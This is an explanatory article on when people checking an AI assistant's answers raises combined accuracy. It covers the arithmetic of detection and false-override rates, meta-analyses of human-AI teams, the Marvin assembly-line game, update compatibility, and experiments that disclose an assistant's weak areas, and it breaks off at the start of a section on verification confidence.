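# How checking automated answers affects the accuracy of people and machines working together

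## Why checking only the weak answers can beat both the person and the machine

People who work with software often receive an answer before they have worked one out themselves. For example, a language model drafts a reply to a legal question, or an image classifier marks a shadow on a scan as suspicious. An automated assistant is a system like these, whose answers a person may accept or check. Researchers in computing, psychology and medicine have run several hundred experiments on how sharing a task between a person and an assistant affects accuracy. They often measure solo accuracy, the share of answers that the person or the assistant gets right alone, and combined accuracy, the share of final answers that are right when the two work together.

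A person can beat their own solo accuracy just by copying the answers of a better assistant. Complementary performance is harder to achieve because the pair must be more accurate than either the person or the assistant alone. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines complementarity similarly, as the conditions under which a team outperforms both people alone and AI systems alone. If its pairs fell short of this standard, an organisation that cared only about accuracy would do better to leave the task to the stronger party.

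Suppose that a person and an assistant are each right 80% of the time. They may still be more accurate together, because the assistant may be nearly perfect on one recognisable kind of question and poor on another. A kind of question on which it errs more often than it does overall is called a weak area, and the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong is its error boundary. A person who knows roughly where that boundary lies can accept the answers that are likely to be right and spend effort on the rest.

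Such weak areas do exist. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI system that rates whether sentences are factually accurate. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, making it much more accurate than the people they recruited. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. A rule that sends such answers to people, usually based on the assistant's confidence, is called routing.

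### Accepting, checking and redoing

Accepting an answer means letting it stand as the final one, and redoing a question means producing a new answer. A check is any work a person does to find out whether the assistant's answer is right, from reading a source to redoing the whole task. Because redoing a question can serve as a check, the two are easy to confuse, but a check need only show whether the answer is right. For example, someone who opens the report an assistant cites and finds that the quoted figure is not in it has exposed an error but still doesn't have the correct figure.

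People can err by accepting a wrong answer (over-reliance) or by failing to use a right one (under-reliance). The most visible form of under-reliance is the false override, in which the person looks at a right answer and rejects it. Checking is supposed to reduce over-reliance, at the risk of some false overrides.

How much checking only the weak answers outperforms both the person and the machine depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that checking catches. This rate can be low even when people put effort into checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people a language model's answers to hard questions and let them research the claims online. The participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the incorrect ones.

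### The arithmetic

Four numbers are enough to work out what a check does. Let *a* be the assistant's accuracy in some area and *d* the detection rate. Let *f* be the rate at which the person flags right answers as wrong, and *r* the chance that a redone answer is right. If the person checks every answer in the area and redoes each one that looks wrong, then

accuracy after a check = *a*(1 − *f*) + *a*·*f*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*d*·*r*

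The first term counts right answers that the person leaves alone. The middle term counts right answers that the person rejects but then reaches again. The last term counts wrong answers that the person catches and corrects.

If the person accepts every answer, *d* and *f* are both zero and the formula reduces to *a*. If the person redoes every answer, both are one and it reduces to *r*. If *d* and *f* are equal but between zero and one, the person is flagging answers at random, and the result falls between *a* and *r*. So within a single area, checking can beat both the person and the machine only if the person flags wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

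In this example, the person and the assistant each answer 80% of 4,000 questions correctly when working alone. The person is equally accurate on both halves of the questions, but the assistant is right 95% of the time on one half and 65% on the other. We set *d* = 0.7, *f* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.8.

In the weak half, the assistant gets 1,300 of 2,000 questions right and 700 wrong. By checking these answers, the person catches 490 of the errors and corrects 392 of them. The person also flags 65 right answers by mistake and, on redoing them, gets 52 right and 13 wrong. This raises the number of right answers in the weak half to 1,679, and accuracy from 65% to 84%. If the person accepts the strong half unchecked, the pair gets 3,579 of 4,000 questions right, or about 89.5%, while either alone would get 80%.

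Part of this gain comes from the person being more accurate than the assistant in the weak half, and requires no checking. If the person ignored the assistant there and answered all 2,000 questions afresh, the pair would reach 87.5%. The remaining two points come from checking, which keeps most of the assistant's right answers and focuses the person's fresh work on the suspicious ones.

If the person also checks the strong half, the check exposes 70 of the 100 errors there, and the person repairs 56. The person also flags 95 right answers and changes 19 of them to wrong ones. The net gain of 37 right answers raises overall accuracy from 89.5% to 90.4%. Each right answer gained takes 54 checks in the strong half, compared with about five in the weak half. Whether the extra 0.9 percentage points are worth another 2,000 checks depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of a check.

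### The point at which checking does harm

The figures for the strong half already hint at the trouble. As the assistant improves, a check has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. Subtracting *a* from the formula leaves the change that a check brings about, and that change is positive only if

(1 − *a*)·*d*·*r* > *a*·*f*·(1 − *r*)

The left side is the share of all answers that the check turns from wrong to right, and the right side is the share that it turns from right to wrong. Solving for *a* gives a ceiling of *d*·*r* / (*d*·*r* + *f*·(1 − *r*)), which is 0.56 / 0.57, or about 98%, with the numbers above. If the assistant is right more often than that, checking lowers accuracy, even without counting the person's time. At 99%, accuracy would fall by about 0.4 percentage points.

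The ceiling is fairly sensitive to *f*. If a person wrongly flags 15% of right answers instead of 5%, the ceiling falls to just under 95%, and the strong half of the example is no longer worth checking. There is no ceiling if *r* is 1, because someone whose redone answers are always right loses only time to a false alarm. For most people on most hard questions, *r* is noticeably below 1.

The condition changes slightly when a question has only two possible answers, because rejecting "genuine" means choosing "fake". The person doesn't redo the question separately, so each wrong answer they reject becomes right and each right answer they reject becomes wrong. Checking then helps only if (1 − *a*)·*d* > *a*·*f*. If the assistant is right 73% of the time, the person must flag wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate of right ones for checking to improve accuracy.

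### When both err on the same questions

The example used a single value for *r*, which assumes that the person is as likely to succeed on a question the assistant missed as on any other. This is often too optimistic, because some questions are hard for everybody, and people and machines may also share sources of error. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists some of these for research work: the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

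The table shows the effect of overlap between the person's mistakes and the assistant's by letting *r* depend on whether the assistant was right. In the upper three rows, the person is still right on 80% of the weak half, but their mistakes fall increasingly on questions the assistant also misses. In the bottom row, the person and the assistant are each right on 95% of one half and 65% of the other, and they miss exactly the same questions.

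| The person's mistakes in the weak half | *r* after an assistant's error | Weak half after checks | All questions after checks | All questions if the person redoes the weak half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the assistant's | 80% | 84.0% | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| Partly shared | 50% | 77.1% | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| All on questions the assistant also misses | 43% | 75.5% | 85.3% | 87.5% |
| Identical to the assistant's | 0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

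The gain from checking falls from 9.5 points to zero, although both parties have a solo accuracy of 80% in every row. In the middle rows, the person would do better to redo the weak half than to check it. A check with a detection rate of 0.7 misses 30% of the errors, and once the person can repair fewer than about 63% of the assistant's errors, those misses lose more correct answers than the check saves. The table probably still overstates the gain from checking, because it holds *d* at 0.7 throughout, and a person who would have made the same mistake is less likely to notice it.

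Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, turn this into a general limit. They measure overlap by error correlation, which is 0 when the two parties' mistakes are independent and 1 when they always err together. A pair that can only choose between its two existing answers can gain accuracy only where those answers differ. If each party is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, their answers differ on 32% of questions at a correlation of 0, 16% at 0.5 and 6.4% at 0.8. Choosing the right answer every time they differ would raise the pair's accuracy to 96%, 88% and 83.2% respectively.

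In practice, a person and a machine must choose between their answers without knowing which is right, using only some indication of how sure each is. Guo and colleagues argue that when the correlation between their errors is above a certain threshold, no rule for choosing by confidence can beat the better party, because the two mostly disagree on cases where both are close to guessing. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average over their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger where one party's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the other's did.

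The general direction seems sound, but the exact threshold needs care. Guo and colleagues write that two parties who are each 80% right can gain only if their error correlation is below 0.8. However, they derive that rule of thumb for accuracies near 50%. At 80%, their printed formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which sets no limit because no correlation can exceed 1. The result also applies only to rules that combine two given answers. Guo and colleagues exclude dialogue in which the parties arrive at new answers, and the theorem does not cover a person who opens a source and finds a fact that neither party had used.

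### How often real pairs succeed

Complementary performance is arithmetically possible with ordinary numbers, but the experimental results are less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together, for a total of 370 comparisons across the experiments.

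People and machines working together did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

That average combines two opposite results. When people were stronger than the machine, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the machine was stronger, as it was in 249 of the 370 comparisons, the pair did worse than the machine alone (*g* = −0.54). Neither explaining the machine's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference.

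Success was not rare, though. Guo and colleagues cite the meta-analysis for a success rate of 30%, but in its supplement, the pair beat its better member in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) on decision tasks scored by accuracy. Those are raw counts, and many of the individual differences may be noise.

One experiment in the collection, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, shows both sides of the split with the same interface and a machine that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The arithmetic for two-way choices fits this. If people's mistakes on the reviews were unrelated to the machine's, those who followed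 their own judgement would reject 55% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.2. They would need a ratio above 2.7 to improve on the machine's accuracy.

The negative average is weak evidence about selective checking, because the experiments hardly tested it. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one of these, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model classified the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person and passed on the rest. The combination was right 84% of the time, against 75% for the model alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people who edited machine-written summaries produced worse ones than people who worked without the machine. The average effect across the three experiments is positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval, from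 −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support a firm conclusion. The meta-analysis also did not record whether participants knew where the machine tended to fail, and selective checking depends on that knowledge.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They report 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. With these newer machines, pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments).

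Dividing the work was associated with better results this time. The difference was statistically significant, but the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors tested. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, and human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, could be used to compare the human-machine pair with the better of the two working alone, because most studies never measured the machine alone. Without that measurement, a study can show that an assistant helps people, but it cannot detect complementary performance.

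A simpler reason for the poor results may also be that most participants had little chance to learn where the machine was weak. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition. Pairs in those conditions did slightly better than their stronger member (*g* = 0.12), and pairs without feedback did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

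The gap was wider when the machine also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This suggests that an explanation mainly helps people who can find out afterwards whether it was any good. The evidence is correlational, because no study gave feedback to only some of its participants. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that directly vary people's opportunities to learn.

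## A factory game in which players learned where the machine fails

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people no practice and never told them which answers were right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) gave participants practice and feedback through a game set on an assembly line. In each round, an assistant called Marvin gives a verdict on whether an object is defective. The player either accepts it or presses a "compute" button that always produces the right answer, then sees the outcome and the money won or lost.

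Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. Bansal and colleagues made errors expensive to imitate high-stakes decisions. They also randomly generated the rule for which objects were defective, and players were not supposed to work it out. Players could score well only by learning the error boundary, for example that Marvin was wrong about small circles.

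### What it pays to know

If Marvin has a probability *p* of being right about an object, accepting its verdict earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8, so the best policy is to accept when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right and to compute otherwise.

Suppose that Marvin is right about exactly 80% of objects. Over 100 rounds, a player who accepts every verdict gains 320 cents on the right ones and loses 320 cents on the wrong ones, so ends up with nothing, as does a player who always computes. A player who knows the error boundary accepts the 80 right verdicts and computes the other 20, which earns an average of 3.2 cents a round, all of it from knowing where Marvin fails.

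The score measures how well people avoid Marvin's errors without needless checks, which is different from combined accuracy. Someone who computes every time gets all 100 answers right and earns nothing, so the game can't show complementary performance.

### One player's path to the rule

Bansal and colleagues follow one player through 100 rounds in which Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The player lost money by accepting Marvin's answer on a small red circle, and soon began to compute whenever one appeared. This rule was over-fitted, meaning it covered only some of the circles Marvin got wrong. The player then extended it to red circles of any size, which still left out the small blue ones.

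After several losses on small blue circles, the player learned to compute for those too. The player made one more mistake on a small red circle before learning the true rule, that the machine has trouble with small circles of any colour. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

The table shows what players would earn by following rules like these, again as an illustration. It assumes that small circles, large circles and other small objects each make up 20% of the objects, and that half of each group is red.

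| When the player computes | Wrong verdicts accepted in 100 rounds | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 0 cents |
| For small red circles | 10 | 1.6 cents |
| For all red circles | 10 | 1.2 cents |
| For all small objects | 0 | 2.4 cents |
| For small circles (the true rule) | 0 | 3.2 cents |
| Always | 0 | 0 cents |

Computing for all small objects is too general a rule, but players earn more with it than with the over-fitted one, because a needless check gives up only 4 cents, while accepting a wrong verdict costs 16. A player who is unsure how far a weak area extends should therefore overestimate it at first.

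Other players also improved with practice, and on average their earnings moved closer to those of someone who knew the boundary perfectly. In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, a dissertation that covers the same experiments, Bansal (2021) reports that the gap closed completely for most players.

These averages probably overstate how well the typical player did. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not playing seriously. That leaves about 19 per condition, and some of those removed may have been trying but never found the rule. The paper also reports no significance tests, so its comparisons between conditions are better evidence of the direction of a difference than of its size.

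### Which boundaries players could learn

The experiments varied how simple the boundary was, how many features each object had, and how reliably the boundary separated errors from successes.

Players scored higher when Marvin had one weak area, such as red squares, than when it had two, such as red squares and small circles. For a given number of features, scores also rose as more conditions were added to the rule defining a single weak area. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the errors becoming more specific.

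Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose from two to seven, perhaps partly because players had more possible rules to consider. If each feature has two values, the number of possible two-condition rules is 4 with two features, 12 with three, and 84 with seven. Most of the extra features were unrelated to Marvin's errors, but players had to find out which ones.

Marvin's reliability made the biggest difference. In three conditions, Marvin was always right outside the weak area and wrong 100%, 85% or 70% of the time inside it. Players' choices improved over time in all three, although they found it harder to trust Marvin and learn the rule when its errors were less consistent. In the last condition, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the weak area and 15% of the time outside, and the share of players making the right choice stayed close to 50% for all 100 rounds.

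The payoffs may explain part of this. In all four conditions, the best policy is to compute inside the weak area and accept outside it. But when Marvin is right only 85% of the time outside the weak area, accepting there earns 1 cent on average instead of 4, and about one in seven objects that look safe brings a loss of 16 cents. A player who has just lost money on a large square can't easily tell whether large squares are a second weak area or the loss was bad luck.

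Errors in real systems often look random in this way because the person and the machine have different information. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor knows whether a patient takes their medication, while the machine has the latest trends in the patient's physical condition. If the machine fails on a pattern in data that the doctor doesn't see, it can give a right recommendation for one patient and a wrong one for another who looks the same to the doctor.

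### When an update moves the weak area

What players learn about Marvin applies only to the version they played with. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game to study what happens when a more accurate version replaces the one players know. The paper calls an update compatible to the extent that the new version stays right where the old one was right. In the experiments, compatible updates raised the team's score, while incompatible updates lowered it even though Marvin had become more accurate.

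The payoffs from *Beyond Accuracy* can illustrate why. Suppose an update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but the remaining errors now fall on objects that the player has learned to accept. A player who keeps computing only for small circles now accepts 70 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones in every 100 rounds, and earnings fall from 3.2 cents a round to 1.2. The player gains nothing from the improvement on small circles because they still compute for all of them, and each new error costs them 20 cents, which is the 16-cent penalty plus the 4 cents they used to earn.

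Even an update to 98% accuracy would lower the player's earnings, to 2.8 cents a round, if all the remaining errors were in the area where the player trusts the machine. The loss lasts until the player learns the new boundary. After an update to 90% accuracy, a player who had learned the new boundary would earn 3.6 cents a round, more than before the update.

Bansal gives a hypothetical example of a similar problem in a hospital. A doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital after discharge, and learns over a year that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. To put figures on this example, suppose that the old errors all fell in a recognisable 5% of patients, and that the doctor decides those cases herself and gets 80% right. Before the update,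 the doctor and the system together are right 99% of the time. Afterwards they are right 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the new system alone.

The new system in this example keeps about 98% of the old system's right answers (93 of every 95). An update can score that high on compatibility and still reduce combined accuracy, because the doctor accepts the few new errors without checking them.

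Normal retraining may not avoid the problem. Bansal and colleagues tested retraining on predictions of reoffending, death in hospital and credit risk, and found that standard methods did not produce compatible updates. They then added a penalty during training for new errors, meaning mistakes on cases that the old version got right. Developers can give up some accuracy for more compatibility by increasing the weight of the penalty. The first gains in compatibility generally reduce accuracy less than later ones.

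The damage from an incompatible update also depends on how soon people notice the change. In the illustration with 90% accuracy, a player would meet one of the new errors after about ten rounds on average and immediately lose 16 cents. Changes are harder to notice without such a signal. In *What Lies Beneath?*, by Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), participants identified historical photographs using face recognition. Each person completed eight searches without being told whether the software was using a 2017 or a 2021 model for each one. Participants had difficulty noticing when the model changed. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* deals with machines that improve, but *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had reduced its performance.

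### How much carries over to real work

The game makes it unusually easy to learn where the machine fails because players get immediate, correct feedback on every decision. In legal work, someone who accepts a wrong citation from a machine may find out months later, or never. Without feedback, people who have fitted a rule about the machine's errors too closely to the cases they have seen have no reason to revise it.

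There is some evidence that people can learn where a machine fails when the task is more realistic. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices in cancer diagnosis trained with or without an AI system, and some then used it on later cases. Of these, the ones who had trained with it departed less from its correct recommendations. They also rejected its incorrect recommendations more often when the researchers set the system's threshold for calling a case malignant at a probability of 95%, but not at a different threshold.

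The compute button is also more reliable than most real checks, which miss some errors and change some right answers to wrong ones. Even people who know exactly where to check would therefore usually gain less from checking than these players did.

Players could not judge the objects themselves, so the game leaves out the knowledge an expert would bring to the task. An accountant, for example, may notice an absurd total without knowing where the software tends to fail. Bansal likewise writes that people need to know when to trust a system unless they can verify its answers efficiently. The game fits best where verification is slow and the answer itself offers few clues to whether it is right.

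What people know about the machine also matters. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* examined a system that classified vessels and made errors unrelated to the vessels' features. People could learn how often the system failed, but it did not fail more on any particular kind of vessel. In the Marvin game, knowing only that Marvin is right 80% of the time would not help players. The same study notes that Bansal and colleagues tracked how players' choices improved but did not test theories of how players learned.

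Understanding how a machine works may not help people recognize its mistakes either. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) studied people who wrote letters with an assistant that the researchers had set up to make some faulty suggestions. Participants who understood the assistant's structure did not consistently correct those suggestions. If anything, they accepted them more readily, and their letters contained more grammatical errors.

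Researchers have done little since 2019 to test the properties of error boundaries outside the game. *Navigating AI Errors*, published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, still says comparisons between different patterns of AI errors are rare.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

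Average bids fell from 27 cents among people who had seen one error to 21 cents among those who had seen five. They would have fallen further, from 45 cents to 25, if people had expected the same error rates to continue and had bid the average payout. Average bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams and those who had seen it fail on hard ones (23 cents against 25). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because such failures are more surprising. They suggest that both patterns may have been equally easy to see, since each followed the complexity of the diagram.

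These averages do not show whether people bid less on the kinds of diagram where they had seen the tool fail, which would be the equivalent of computing for small circles. Anthis and colleagues propose that future experiments vary how easily people can learn the error pattern separately from task difficulty.

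## Experiments that told people where the machine is weak

Players in the Marvin game learned the error boundary by losing money. A developer who has tested an assistant often already knows some of its weak areas and could tell people about them. Researchers have tried this with disclosures ranging from one sentence beside an answer to a short training course.

### A sentence beside the answer

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested the idea with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, identifying birds and classifying satellite images. In each task, about 25 people worked alone and about 25 saw an assistant's answers. Another 25 or so also saw "behavior descriptions", sentences about how the assistant performs on a particular kind of case.

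Each participant judged 30 items. The assistant was a mock-up, so the researchers could choose where it failed. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one weak area, and one of five from another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, although the researchers told participants it was 90%.

The descriptions appeared only on the ten items from the weak areas. For hotel reviews, they gave the assistant's accuracy as 40% on reviews under 50 words and 20% on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they gave the rates at which the assistant confused cactus wrens with house wrens (60%) and red-headed with red-bellied woodpeckers (80%). The satellite descriptions gave confusion rates for golf courses and meadows (60%) and for glaciers and clouds (80%).

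The combined accuracies quoted earlier from the 2024 meta-analysis, 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds, appear to be the scores of people who saw the descriptions. Both are significantly higher than the scores of people working alone, but neither is significantly higher than the score of people who had the assistant without the descriptions. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the descriptions. On the satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, and the assistant did not significantly change their overall accuracy, with or without descriptions.

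The descriptions did not always help on the items they were shown with. On the ordinary reviews, people who saw descriptions on other reviews were about 20 points more accurate than unaided people, which accounts for nearly all of their overall gain. Where the assistant was weak, the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew the assistant was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it.

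But each review had only two possible answers, so the opposite of an answer that is right 20% of the time is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer without a warning and reversed every answer with one would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%, without reading any of them.

The warning about woodpeckers is the clearest case of a disclosure working as intended. People who saw only the assistant's answers did worse on woodpeckers than people working alone, because they trusted answers that were mostly wrong. People who also saw the warning did not do worse. The warning about wrens made no significant difference.

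The descriptions did not clearly reduce people's accuracy in any task on items the assistant got right. The most consistent effect was that people relied more on the assistant for ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an assistant seems more dependable once people know what kinds of errors it makes. But people did not say they trusted the assistant more, and their ratings of its helpfulness did not change.

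### A warning that misses half the errors

These disclosures named two weak areas that contained seven of the assistant's eight errors. Real disclosures rarely cover errors that well. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested a disclosure that pointed to only half of the assistant's errors. Its 272 participants predicted from a table of personal details whether someone in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they made 40 predictions and learned after each one whether they were right. The assistant was right on 32 of the 40.

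To find the assistant's weak areas, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to group people by how often the assistant was right about them. Participants in one condition then saw two figures beside each answer, for example "AI Overall Accuracy: 80%" and "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". They did not learn what made the individuals similar.

People working alone were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw only the assistant's answers scored 79.0%, and those also told that it was right 80% of the time overall scored 79.6%. People shown the assistant's accuracy for similar individuals scored 81.5%, significantly better than people working alone. That is only slightly above the assistant's own 80%, so it is weak evidence of complementary performance. People shown the assistant's confidence in each answer did about as well, at 82.5%.

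The researchers chose the cases so that the displayed accuracy was below 80% for four of the assistant's eight errors and misleadingly high for the other four. This design separates the good and bad effects of the disclosure. The table applies the study's fitted models to a 37-year-old (the average age of participants) who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

| The assistant's answer | Cases out of 40 | Chance of following it without the disclosure | Chance of following it with the disclosure |
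|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 32 | 93% | 97% |
| Wrong, with a low accuracy displayed | 4 | 61% | 47% |
| Wrong, with a high accuracy displayed | 4 | 85% | 91% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The disclosure reduced over-reliance on flagged errors and increased it on unflagged ones. It also reduced false overrides, which matters most for the total because right answers are so common. Over 40 decisions in this example, the person gains a little over one correct decision by following more right answers, gains about half of one by rejecting more flagged errors, and loses about a quarter of one by accepting more unflagged errors. The average score actually rose somewhat less, by one decision in 40.

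Behzad and colleagues found the same side effect that appeared in the experiment with hotel reviews. When people are told where an assistant is weak, they also learn where it is strong, and much of the benefit can come from the checks they stop making. The danger is that they will treat every answer without a warning as safe.

### A short course on when to use the machine

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the machine's weak areas or already knew them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for weak areas and then taught people the results. The participants' main task was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light.

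The method begins by having 25 people judge photographs both with and without the assistant. Software uses their choices to estimate where people rely on the assistant too much or too little. It then looks for clusters of similar photographs in which one piece of advice, to use the assistant's answer or to ignore it, would correct many of those choices. A language model describes each cluster based on examples from inside and outside it, and revises the description when the software finds counterexamples.

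New participants took a course with one lesson per cluster. In each lesson, they judged a photograph, found out whether they and the assistant were right, and then read the description, the advice, and how accurate people and the assistant were on that cluster. They could also browse more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Each condition had 50 people, who judged 20 photographs. Among those with the assistant but no course, combined accuracy was 77.2%, slightly below what people or the assistant achieved alone. The course raised it to 82.6%, a significant difference, and cut the time per photograph from 7.8 seconds to 5.9. It also made people choose the assistant's answer more often, from 16.5% of cases to 25.5%. The paper does not report separate results for when the assistant was right and when it was wrong, so the gain could come from people catching more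 of its errors, accepting more of its right answers, or both.

It is also unclear how much the descriptions contributed. Another group practised with feedback on examples from clusters that a different method had found, but read no descriptions. They scored 80.4%, not significantly better than people who had no course. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that practice alone does not explain the gain. But the two courses' scores differed by 2.2 points, only slightly more than the standard error of that difference, so chance could easily explain it.

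The second task used multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as marketing, anatomy and machine learning, with GPT-3.5 as the assistant. The course had no effect on this task. The table shows these results beside those for income prediction.

| Task | Person alone | Assistant alone | Pair without the added disclosure or course | Pair with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 78.0% | 80% | 79.0% | 81.5% |
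| Traffic lights | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Exam questions | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

In the experiment with exam questions, everyone who worked with the assistant had already seen a card with its accuracy by subject, such as 43% for machine learning and 85% for management and marketing. The experiment tested only what the course added to the card, so its result doesn't show that disclosing weak subjects is useless. GPT-3.5 also explained each answer in a sentence, and some explanations described the answer as uncertain.

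Repeating the advice during the task did not help either. People who took no course but saw a recommendation beside each exam question scored 69.8%, about five points below those with the assistant and the card alone. The drop is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They also took six seconds longer per question. For traffic lights, people who had both the course and the recommendations scored 79.9%, compared with 82.6% for those who had only the course.

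### What people assume when nobody tells them

Most people who use a language model get no course or card describing its weak areas, so they have to guess them from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

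For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change seemed likely. Software could predict from the text of the questions when people would revise their estimates, which suggests that people generalise in consistent ways. For instance, someone who sees the model answer a college physics question correctly may infer that it can also do elementary maths, but conclude nothing about Japanese literature.

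That inference would be reasonable about a person, but it can mislead when a machine's combination of skills differs from a person's. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students normally learn first.

A user may correctly limit the weaker model to arithmetic but trust the stronger one with all three kinds of question. If each kind comes up equally often, the weaker model answers all the questions it gets correctly, while the stronger one answers only two-thirds of its questions correctly, even though it can answer every question that the weaker one can.

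In the paper's notation, a model's accuracy in use is the sum over all questions *x* of *h*(*x*)·*t*(*x*), where *h*(*x*) is the share of its use that falls on question *x*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A standard test fixes *h* in advance, but in practice *h* depends on what people believe about the model. When mistakes did little harm, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes did serious harm, and people should use a model only where they are very sure of it, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose for them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

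These results describe old models, and newer ones may fail in different places. The evidence on how people generalise should stay valid longer, because the survey asked about unnamed, hypothetical models. To find out how wrong people's expectations are today, researchers would have to compare them with current models' performance.

In the April 2026 diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, failures on easy tasks, where people don't expect them, did not clearly lower people's bids more than failures on hard tasks did. But two earlier studies that they cite found that people judged a model less accurate after errors on easy tasks. In the diagram experiment too, such errors lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be slightly more than errors on hard tasks did. People's stated opinions of a tool and their willingness to use it can therefore change separately. Similarly, in the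 study by Cabrera and colleagues, people's reliance changed but their reported trust did not.

Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing alignment, which is how well a tool's strengths match a person's prior expectations, from clarity, which is how sure the person is about what the tool can do. A calculator is nothing like a human mathematician, but people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. On this account, a disclosure can make up for poor alignment. A user who has read that the stronger model in the calculus example fails at single-variable problems can act on that even if it seems counterintuitive.

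### Confidence in one's own checking

People who know where to check may still overestimate how well they can check. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. Each time, participants solved four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, from a percentage calculation to a constrained optimisation problem. Those who used ChatGPT also said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

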